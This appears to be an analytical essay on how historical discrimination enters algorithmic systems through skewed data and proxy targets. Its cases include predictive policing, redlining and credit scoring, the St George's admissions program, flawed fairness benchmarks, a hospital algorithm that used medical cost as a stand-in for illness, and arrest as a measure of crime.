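In the records that Ensign and colleagues took from this study, Oakland's busiest area had 609 drug incidents and an area they picked at random had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Survey-based estimates of daily drug use in the same two areas were 3.69 and 2.36, a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1.

The Oakland study has limits, which critics soon pointed out. Oakland was not using the software, and PredPol said that it did not predict drug crime. The survey also locates drug users by where they live, and people may take drugs elsewhere. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that drug crime was the only kind for which an outside survey existed to compare with police files, and that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. This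 is a fair answer on the records, since an enormous number of people would have to travel to produce a gap of that size. It is weaker on the feedback, because the 20% was assumed rather than measured.

### Are some police records less distorted?

Developers of these systems reply that burglary counts depend much less than drug possession counts on where officers have been. A householder who comes home to a broken window usually calls the police, whether or not a patrol is nearby.

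The urn model partly supports them. When it uses only the crimes that patrols discover, it sends every officer to Oakland's busiest area. When Ensign and colleagues added residents' reports and gave them half the weight, the error shrank. The busiest area has 56.7% of the estimated drug use in the two busiest areas combined, but their formula would give it about 60% of the patrols. In the comparison with the randomly chosen area, it would get about 66% instead of 61%. These errors are modest, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

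*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomized experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received a daily map with twenty target boxes, each 500 feet square. Random assignment determined whether PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst chose that day's boxes. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the inputs were crimes that people had reported. The shares of arrests by race did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes were roughly twice as high on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

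Two of the three researchers had founded PredPol, as The Markup (2021) points out, and independent studies are scarce because the vendors have not published their raw data. A larger problem is that the analysts worked from the same department's information, so the trial could show that the algorithm was no worse than they were, but not that either was fair. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because the two methods alternated at random within each division and such a loop would have affected the records behind both kinds of map. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether arrests were biased to begin with. They also warn, in agreement with Lum, that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

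Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction in which the more often police visit a district, the smaller the share of crimes discovered there that enters the data. In the example, North gets two-thirds of the patrols, so the police discard two-thirds of its 200 records and keep about 67. South gets one-third, so they discard a third of its 100 records and also keep about 67. The two districts now have equal numbers of records, which matches their equal levels of offending. In simulation, applying this method to PredPol's inputs brought its predictions close to the estimated drug-use rates, though they remained noisy.

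The correction answers part of the charge of amnesia because it accounts for the police department's own conduct. It requires a log of where patrols went and assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail without this assumption. They also define effective policing as patrolling in proportion to crime, which leaves open whether a city should send patrols after drug users at all.

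### Data from periods of unlawful policing

If officers invented crimes, a log of their patrols would not correct the data. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) found thirteen places, including Chicago, New York and New Orleans, that had used or developed predictive systems while their police were under government investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the system. The researchers could not tell whether this was true of the other four.

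Evidence that a predictive policing system could have used discriminatory police data is weaker than evidence that it did, and readers of the study by Richardson and colleagues sometimes miss the difference. The researchers had strong evidence of use only for Chicago. Federal investigators who reviewed the Chicago police's records from 2011 to 2016 found unconstitutional conduct that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. The department meanwhile kept a "heat list" of about 400 people it expected to be involved in violence, based partly on arrest data. In late 2013 a commander visited one of them, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing further crimes.

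Police misconduct can make crime and arrest figures too high or too low. In New York, some commanders persuaded victims not to file complaints, which kept the figures for serious crime low, while some officers planted evidence to meet arrest quotas. The Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. They discovered this only in 2015, when they were already working with PredPol, though nobody has shown that the wrong figures entered the software. A general rule such as "discount the arrests from poor districts" would not correct errors like these, because they do not all inflate the same districts' figures.

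Richardson and colleagues also noticed that when a court orders a police department to change its practices after a scandal, a monitor checks that it does, but the old records stay in the database. The court rarely considers what to do with them. This is a very literal case of the institutional forgetting that concerns the critics, though courts and police departments are more responsible for it than computer scientists are.

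They also doubt that calls from the public are a reliable record of crime. People who distrust the police report less crime, and some callers make false reports. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2018 that it was an open question whether calls for service are racially biased. So residents' reports are probably a better record of burglary than arrests are of drug use, but a city would have to check how much better for each type of crime.

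### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and several other US departments gave up similar tools, but predictive policing continued. A US overview from July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, considers careful, transparent prediction of where crime will occur a natural extension of "hot spots" policing, which has strong evidence behind it, but finds the record of other uses more mixed. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who then stopped drivers not suspected of any specific crime (summarised on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page). The checks that researchers devised for crime maps do not cover bank records, which have their own history.

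Britain is expanding its use of predictive policing. In February 2025, Amnesty International UK reported that at least 33 UK police forces had used predictive tools, 32 to make predictions about places and 11 about individuals. Amnesty wants the government to ban both uses. It points out that police stopped and searched 24.5 of every 1,000 Black people in the year to March 2023, against 5.9 of every 1,000 white people, and that 69% of searches led to no further action. The data that goes into such tools can therefore be very unequal, but we would need a comparison with similar areas that did not use the software to tell whether it made policing more unequal.

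Six months later ministers announced a crime map of England and Wales, due to be fully operational by 2030. According to the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, it will draw on data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders. A second phase began in April 2026. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) says it covers knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and anti-social behaviour, all mapped at street level. RUSI's *Police Reform at a Glance* reports that a new national centre for AI in policing is to receive £115 million over three years.

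The Los Angeles trial offers some reassurance about the theft predictions, because shops and householders report theft themselves. It offers much less about knife possession, which police often discover only by searching people, so a map of it would partly show where police had searched in the past.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover most predictions about places, the kind the feedback studies examined.

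### How housing policy shapes lending records

Lenders, like police patrols, see only the results of their own choices, because the people they refuse never get the chance to repay. When lenders refuse a whole neighbourhood for thirty years, its residents don't build up a repayment record or the wealth that comes from owning a house.

*Beyond Fairness* (So et al., 2022) examines the second of these losses using historical census data and recent mortgage applications. It traces the wealth of each racial group in the US partly to redlining, racial covenants (deed clauses that barred sale to Black buyers), exclusionary zoning and predatory lending. A lending algorithm treats low wealth as a given fact about the applicant. Most measures count refusing the loan as fair, because the applicant is a greater risk. Unlike the police files, these records may be completely accurate. Better record-keeping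 would not help, so the paper proposes reparative lending instead.

Economic historians disagree about which of two federal agencies' policies did the damage. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, founded in 1933, refinanced the mortgages of people about to lose their homes. In the second half of the 1930s it drew maps of more than 200 cities and used red for the neighbourhoods it considered riskiest. The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934, insured new mortgages, and its underwriting manual recommended racial covenants.

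Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder argued in 2021 that the maps themselves did lasting harm. They compared neighbourhoods on either side of the map lines, adjusting statistically for existing differences, and found that areas with the lower grade later had less home ownership, lower house values and more segregation. The agency mapped only cities above a certain population, so they also compared cities just above and just below that cut-off. Those just above it did worse in similar ways.

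Fishback, Rose, Snowden and Storrs reached a different conclusion from loan records. From the start, before the maps existed, the Federal Housing Administration avoided the poor urban neighbourhoods where most Black city-dwellers lived. It had its own block-by-block data, and its lending pattern hardly changed after the maps were made. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation lent widely in those neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners. In a separate study of the mapmaking, Fishback and other co-authors estimated that racial bias in the grading explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in the red zones. Most of those households were there because earlier discrimination had pushed them into the poorest districts.

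The two sets of findings do not fully contradict each other. Private lenders may have reacted to the maps, or to the same conditions that the mapmakers saw, even if the Federal Housing Administration ignored the maps. But the evidence on loans is more direct, and it suggests that the agency probably did the larger harm. Both sides accept that federal policy shut Black neighbourhoods out of cheap credit.

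The dispute matters to anyone who wants to include history in a model. Scholars have digitised the red maps, so an engineer can easily add a "redlined in the 1930s" column to a dataset. If Fishback and co-authors are right, that column records one agency's opinions and misses most of the other agency's refusals, so using it could create a separate problem by misrepresenting past discrimination.

Some of this distortion can be measured. Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files are thin (short or sparse borrowing histories). The design of the scoring formula contributed little. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by about half. This is a strong form of the technical reply because it separates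 the part of a disparity that better information could remove from the rest. The remaining half is closer to what concerns So and co-authors.

### St George's Hospital

Past decisions can enter a formula directly, as they did in an admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program in the 1970s to do the first screening of applicants. He studied how the selection panel graded application forms and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its grades had a 90% to 95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

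Two doctors at the school became suspicious and alerted the Commission for Racial Equality, the body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found that the program used names and places of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and being a woman took off 3 on average. Lowry and Macpherson's *A Blot on the Profession* described the case in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988. As many as 60 of about 2,500 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their race or sex.

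By its own standard the program worked. Franglen had asked for agreement with the panel and got it, and the panel had been marking down women and people with foreign names. An accuracy check would have found nothing wrong, because the panel's grades were the thing to be matched. (Using health costs to stand for illness creates a similar trap.)

Lowry and Macpherson also noted that St George's admitted a larger share of ethnic minority students than most London medical schools, so the computer probably did not make it unusually discriminatory. Other schools were presumably discriminating as much or more by hand, so nobody could read off the penalty for a foreign name. The program preserved the bias of the 1970s, but it also provided proof of that bias, which is a reason to prefer a formula that outsiders can inspect to a committee whose reasoning is hidden from them.

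### Datasets that have lost their origins

Franglen knew where the grades came from, but researchers who test fairness methods mostly download a standard dataset and depend on the accompanying notes for what they know about it. Washington, Rhue and colleagues argue in *Uncoupling Inequality* (2022) that oversights in these benchmarks spread because companies and later researchers treat the benchmarks as a standard of quality, even though they began as material for experiments.

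The best-known dispute in the field was based on data of this kind. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to analyse COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Those records treat "Hispanic" as a race, which the US census did not. Hundreds of papers had cited ProPublica's story by the time Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) wrote *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. They asked ProPublica's Jeff Larson how the county had decided each defendant's race, and he did not know. The defendants may have stated it themselves, or an officer may have judged by looking at them.

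The Boston Housing dataset has a stranger column. Two economists, Harrison and Rubinfeld, assembled it in 1978 from 506 census tracts to estimate what people would pay for cleaner air. One variable, called B, is

B = 1000 × (Bk − 0.63)²

where Bk is the Black share of the town's population. The formula expresses a theory. Harrison and Rubinfeld supposed that white buyers' prejudice would lower prices as the Black share rose from zero, but that in towns with a large Black majority, segregation would push prices up again because Black buyers had few other places to go. They built the turning point, 63%, into the data.

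A town with no Black residents has a B of 396.9. Towns that are 53% and 73% Black both have a B of 10, so a user cannot always recover the original figure. The ambiguity affects every town where the Black share is above 26%, and M. Carlisle drew attention to it in a 2019 essay. By then thousands of students had practised predicting house prices with the dataset, which came with scikit-learn, a popular free software library. A student who left B in was treating a 1970s theory about white prejudice as a measurement. Scikit-learn's developers removed the dataset in 2022 and explained why, so in this case the technical community eventually examined the history and acted on it.

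The third example involves a bad code list rather than a theory of race or sex. The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made in the 1970s. In a 2022 survey, Fabris and co-authors found that it was one of the three most used datasets in fairness research, along with Adult and COMPAS. Researchers used it to test whether a model treats men and women equally, and took each customer's sex from a column that combines it with marital status. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping compared the published codes with older German sources and found that several were wrong.

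| Code | Customers | Published meaning | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Man, divorced or separated | Man, divorced or separated |
| 2 | 310 | Woman, divorced, separated or married | Woman who is not single, or single man |
| 3 | 548 | Single man | Man, married or widowed |
| 4 | 92 | Man, married or widowed | Single woman |

A researcher who follows the published list would count the 310 customers with code 2 as the women and everyone else as the men. But code 2 includes an unknown number of single men, and the 92 single women would be counted as men. No one can recover the sex of the customers with code 2 from the file, so any result about men and women that relies on this column is unsound. Whoever compiled the dataset also heavily oversampled bad loans, so its base rate of 70% good loans reveals little about the bank's customers.

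This was a clerical mistake, and ordinary checking exposed it without any theory of structural injustice. It still supports the critics on one point, because the file had been public since 1994 and, according to its published codes, the bank had not lent to a single unmarried woman. People studying discrimination against women could have noticed and questioned this at any time in those twenty-five years.

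## How does the choice of what to predict carry discrimination forward?

At St George's Hospital, the panel's grades served as a proxy for which applicants would become good doctors, which nobody could look up. Institutions often want to predict things that no file contains, such as how ill a patient will be next year or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers therefore train the model on a recorded proxy, such as medical bills or arrests. If discrimination affected how the proxy relates to the real outcome, a model that predicts the proxy accurately will carry that discrimination forward, even when every record is correct.

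### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the problem using terms from the social sciences. A construct is a quantity that people care about but cannot observe directly, such as illness, teaching ability or the risk of reoffending. To measure it, someone has to choose recorded quantities and make assumptions about how they relate to it. Construct validity is how well the resulting measure captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the measure and the construct, and that computer scientists tend to miss it because they treat the two as the same thing.

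Britain's Universal Credit benefit system, for example, worked out a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefit. The record of each payment was correct, but the total was a bad measure of monthly income.

As at St George's, checking how accurately a model predicts its target cannot show that the target is a bad one.

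### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

Many US hospitals run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these products. The software took a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race, and predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the program. For patients above the 55th, the software prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them.

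The researchers studied 49,618 primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. They had the patients' health records as well as the commercial algorithm's inputs, target and scores, which outsiders rarely get to see.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores. The researchers calculated from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

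Obermeyer and colleagues simulated who would have qualified for the program without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which could not be known in advance. The 46.5% is therefore a measure of how large the gap was, and a real model would probably produce a lower share.

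### Why the algorithm passed a check on cost

An auditor who tested the algorithm against its own target would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with a median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. With R for the score, C for cost and H for illness, the results were roughly:

- E(C | R, Black) = E(C | R, White), so the score was calibrated for cost.
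- E(H | R, Black) > E(H | R, White), so it was not calibrated for illness.

Both can be true because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less on average. The relationship has the same form as the one between offences and police records:

cost = need × spending per unit of need

Suppose the health system spends $1,000 per unit of need on Group 1 and 20% less, $800, on Group 2. A program admits everyone whose predicted cost is $10,000 or more. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, a member of Group 1 qualifies with 10 units of need, while a member of Group 2 must have 10,000 / 800 = 12.5 units, which is 25% more. If spending per unit of need is lower by a fraction d, the extra need required is 1/(1 − d) − 1, so members of a group that gets half the spending have to be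 twice as ill to qualify.

Now suppose the two groups are equal in size and in need, and a model's inputs include each person's need but nothing that indicates their group. It would predict the average cost, $900 per unit of need, for everyone. Patients with 10 units would all get a prediction of $9,000 and an equal chance of a place. But their care would actually cost $10,000 in Group 1 and $8,000 in Group 2, so the model would fail the check on cost. An auditor who required the model to pass that check would make the selection less fair.

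Experiments with several standard datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) fit this reasoning. A distorted target did more damage when the other columns strongly predicted people's group. In two datasets where they predicted it only weakly, even the heaviest distortion made no significant difference to the fairness measure. Leaving race out of the hospital algorithm did not prevent the problem, perhaps because the claims data was still correlated with race. Black patients, for instance, had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

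Averages for the whole sample could also have reassured an auditor. Black patients had slightly higher scores than White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and cost 12% more, but they had 58% more chronic conditions.

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity. Applying the list to this case, largely as they do, shows which questions could have exposed the fault.

| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
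|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, because sicker people usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures? | Agreement with other cost-based scores would prove little |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something unrelated to the construct? | Yes, it picks up how much providers spend on each race |
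| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model leaves out? | Unequally, since equal scores go with unequal health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | Poorly, since it understates known racial gaps in health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker patients lose places to healthier ones |

### Why providers spent less

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lower spending. Black patients are more often poor, and poor patients find it harder to get care even when insured, because of distance, transport, jobs and childcare. Race may also affect care directly. In a randomized trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Other research had found that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for example in their pain tolerance, and that Black patients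 have less trust in the health system. Some studies trace this distrust partly to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis. The researchers concluded that "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health system reduced these patients' use of care.

Benjamin objects to that wording in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, published in the same issue of *Science*, and attributes the unequal costs to a history of segregated hospitals, racist teaching in medical schools and unequal insurance. Benjamin argues that Black patients "are valued less" rather than that they "cost less", and shifts the question from whether Black patients lack trust to whether medical institutions deserve it. The usual name "Tuskegee study" obscures who was responsible by leaving out the Public Health Service, which was in the official title.

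Benjamin imagines this software assessing Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five with cancer, when she arrives at Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951. The software does not take race into account, but it predicts that her care will cost little because hospitals have spent little on patients like her. The staff send her home, and she dies of the cancer. In reality, the hospital admitted Lacks to its segregated ward, and she also died of the cancer.

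The objection is partly about language, since Obermeyer and colleagues do discuss discrimination by doctors, but it also affects the remedy. A hospital might respond to low trust by trying to persuade patients, but if institutions are untrustworthy, they would have to change their own conduct. The data from this hospital cannot show how much each cause contributed. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap there. Neither publication measures how much segregation in the 1950s affected spending in 2013, although the history makes unequal spending unsurprising.

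### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, each on a different target. They fitted each model on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Target in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
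|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. (The 14.1% is for the researchers' own cost model, so it differs from the 17.7% for the commercial one.) The selected patients also accounted for about a quarter less of total spending. Cost would be a valid target for a hospital that ran the program only to find its most expensive patients. But the evidence shows that these programs don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent medical crises, which is a reason to predict illness or avoidable costs instead.

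Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Within each band of scores, choosing patients at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those predicted to have the most conditions would have given 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and fitting procedure. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. At the time of publication, the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a future version of the product.

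### Was this a technical repair?

This case gives technical researchers a strong reply to the critics. A statistical audit found the bias, and a new column of data removed most of it without first reforming American medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable" (in machine learning, a "label" is the recorded target). Other researchers have taken up the lesson. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms, mentions as background that a model can accurately predict a target that unequal access to care has distorted.

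Critical scholars can answer that finding the repair required knowing how care is distributed. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves write that new targets require "deep understanding of the domain", and they note that researchers had known about the lower spending on Black patients for at least two decades. The industry did not act on that knowledge. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so a company could have ranked first without learning anything about the problem.

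The critics' answer supports a modest version of the charge of sociopolitical amnesia. Anyone with the scores, the diagnoses and the patients' race could have found the gap without knowing about segregated hospitals. Knowing the history mainly gives researchers a reason to make the comparison. The case is therefore mixed evidence for the claim that leaving out history does harm. The algorithm passed an obvious check while disadvantaging people in a way a historian of medicine might have predicted, but an audit then found the fault, and changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of it.

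The new target did not remove the effects of past discrimination either. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the records miss illnesses among people with poor access to doctors. If undiagnosed illness was more common among Black patients, the true gap in illness at equal scores was larger than 26%. A better score also does not close the $1,801 spending gap. Benjamin points out that if institutions valued Black patients equally, the original tool might have worked similarly for everyone.

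The study also covered only one algorithm at one medical center. The manufacturer's national analysis makes it unlikely that the bias was peculiar to that center, though this analysis used a single measure of bias. The figure of 200 million people a year, often cited alongside the study, is an industry estimate for all tools of this type. The researchers measured who qualified for extra help and did not follow patients to see whether missing out made them sicker.

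### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Courts have a similar problem that is harder to solve. The documentation for COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica analysed, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". But police arrest some innocent people, and many offenders escape arrest. Jacobs and Wallach argue that by relying on arrests, COMPAS "can only exacerbate racist policing practices".

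The evidence on violent crime is more complicated. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) calculated how often violent offences led to an arrest, using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, each of whom was either Black or White.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
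|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Suppose two men, one White and one Black, each have a 30% chance of committing one aggravated assault after release. At these arrest rates, the White man's chance of rearrest is 0.30 × 0.62 = 18.6%, and the Black man's is 0.30 × 0.44 = 13.2%. A score that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate the White man as more dangerous, although the two are equally likely to offend. For drug and traffic offences, the error is probably reversed, because minorities face a higher risk of arrest for them. A score that predicts any rearrest combines these errors, and no single adjustment by race would correct it.

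Much of the difference in assault arrests between Black and White offenders depends on where the offence took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's recorded simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and that residents with a long experience of police misconduct may be less willing to help the police. Either explanation would make Memphis's low arrest rate a result of past discrimination, even though that rate lowers the recorded risk of Black offenders.

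These figures leave out crimes that nobody reported, and the records mostly count Hispanic people as White. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size and even the direction of the apparent effect of race depended on which cases they analyzed. So the table is good evidence that arrest is an unreliable measure of violent offending, but weak evidence about how individual officers treat Black and White suspects.

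Fairness research has largely avoided this problem. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, report that most tests for racial bias in risk scores in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime, and that little research has tried to measure how much bias the arrest records cause. One exception is Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), who developed a way to estimate unobserved offences and so quantify the error.

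A hospital can predict diagnoses instead of cost because it already records them, but courts have no record of undetected crimes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that collecting better outcome data could put people under more surveillance. The hospital study's optimism therefore applies best where someone has already recorded a better measure.

### Methods for detecting a bad target

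Researchers have since tried to catch such targets before anyone uses the model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, estimate how much data a simple neural network needs to learn the pattern of patients in each group who share an outcome. If the network needs very different amounts for "high-risk" Black and White patients, the outcome probably picks out different kinds of people in each group. In a test on the health-cost problem with 1,024 patients, the network needed about 39% more data for one group than for the other when the outcome was total cost (a gap of 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). When the outcome was chronic conditions, the gap was not significantly different from zero. The method found the known fault from a small sample, but people still had to supply the list of possible targets,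 and chronic conditions were on it because of the earlier study.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a model is really predicting something it should not. The analyst names one or more acceptable outcomes and one forbidden outcome, such as race. The model passes if its average error, after recalibration for each outcome, is reliably larger for the forbidden outcome than for every acceptable one. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing the test is inconclusive, but Coston recommends that developers then reconsider the whole task instead of adjusting the model until a fairness measure improves.

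The hospital algorithm might well have passed this test with race as the forbidden outcome, since a model can predict costs well and race badly. An analyst could have caught the fault with this test only by naming high cost as the forbidden outcome and illness as the acceptable one, which would have required already suspecting the problem.

Analysts increasingly let language models choose what to predict. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite an experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Their own study concerns a related error, in which past decisions changed the recorded outcomes. Suppose each child in a group has a 40% chance of coming to harm without help, and social workers help half of them, which cuts their risk to 10%. Harm is then recorded in 25% of cases. A model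 that learns this figure will understate the risk to such a child without help. The agency needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help for a child with features X, but the model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under past decisions.

One solution is to train the predictive model only on records of children who got no help. This works if the records include everything relevant that social workers considered, and if some children of every type went without help. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the prompt gave no guidance, the six older models never dealt with the problem in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure,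 99% to 100% of responses were correct.

In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without guidance, the text mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not adequately account for this effect. Hoffmann similarly criticized researchers who acknowledge structural causes but leave them out of the analysis. The experiment did not test proxies such as cost, which have no comparably simple correction.

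Sometimes no good target is available. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody can know whether the patient would have woken up. Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes in several ways, but each relies on an assumption that is false or impossible to check. The method they choose can affect whether a future patient gets treatment.

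Even a valid measure can serve the wrong purpose. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues that construct validity establishes whether a measure captures its construct, but not whether researchers should pursue that construct. The paper offers ten prompts for ethics committees and journal reviewers, who would ask researchers to justify their targets and categories before looking at performance. Jacobs and Wallach already cover some of this in the consequential aspect of construct validity, which concerns the kind of world the measurements help to create. In the hospital case, someone had to decide whether the program existed to save money or to help the sickest patients, and could not have decided this by testing the data.

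## How do fairness papers treat race and its history?

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients only because the hospital had recorded each patient's race. Most fairness measures need this kind of record, so someone has to decide which races to list and who belongs to each. One way to test the claim that fairness research leaves history out is to check whether researchers explain these decisions. A researcher who had considered where racial categories came from would probably give a reason for choosing a particular set.

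### Fourteen ways to list the races

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers that discuss race and fairness, all published between 2018 and 2020 at the field's main conference, now called FAccT. Twenty-four mention race as an example or discuss it only in general terms. Another 12 put a group variable into their mathematics and let the user decide which groups it stands for. The remaining 24 name specific races or skin tones, using 14 different sets of categories. Eleven of these compare Black people with white people. None uses the exact categories of the US census, and only three say what they did with multiracial people. One gave them a "mixed" label, one counted them as "other" and one left them out.

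How researchers group applicants by race can determine whether a system meets a fairness criterion. Suppose a bank approves 65 of 100 white applicants, 50 of 100 Black applicants and 80 of 100 Asian applicants. White and non-white applicants both have a 65% approval rate, so demographic parity holds between those two groups, but comparing white with Black applicants shows a gap of 15 percentage points. Abdu and colleagues warn that a company could use this freedom to choose groups to hide discrimination.

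Only 13 of the 60 papers give any reason for their categories, and only five of those base that reason on the setting they study. Others say that the data came that way, or that their algorithm could handle only two groups. One paper had no data on race or any other protected attribute, so it used the first column in the dataset that had two values.

This is fairly good evidence that history seldom shaped how researchers chose racial categories in the field's early years. It is weaker evidence of what they knew, because some may have had reasons they didn't publish. One person coded all the papers, and Abdu and colleagues note that the conference has since become more self-critical. Papers can also have good reasons to use different categories. For example, skin tone is a sensible category in a study of cameras, because manufacturers have calibrated them for lighter skin.

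### How often do papers say who is harmed?

A larger survey measured something less directly related to history. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) annotated 526 papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences from 2018 to 2021. They found that 40% did not mention any effect of algorithms on particular people or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only in passing. Between 2018 and 2021, however, the share with no mention fell from 61% to 29%, and the share with substantial discussion of unequal effects rose from 12% to 37%.

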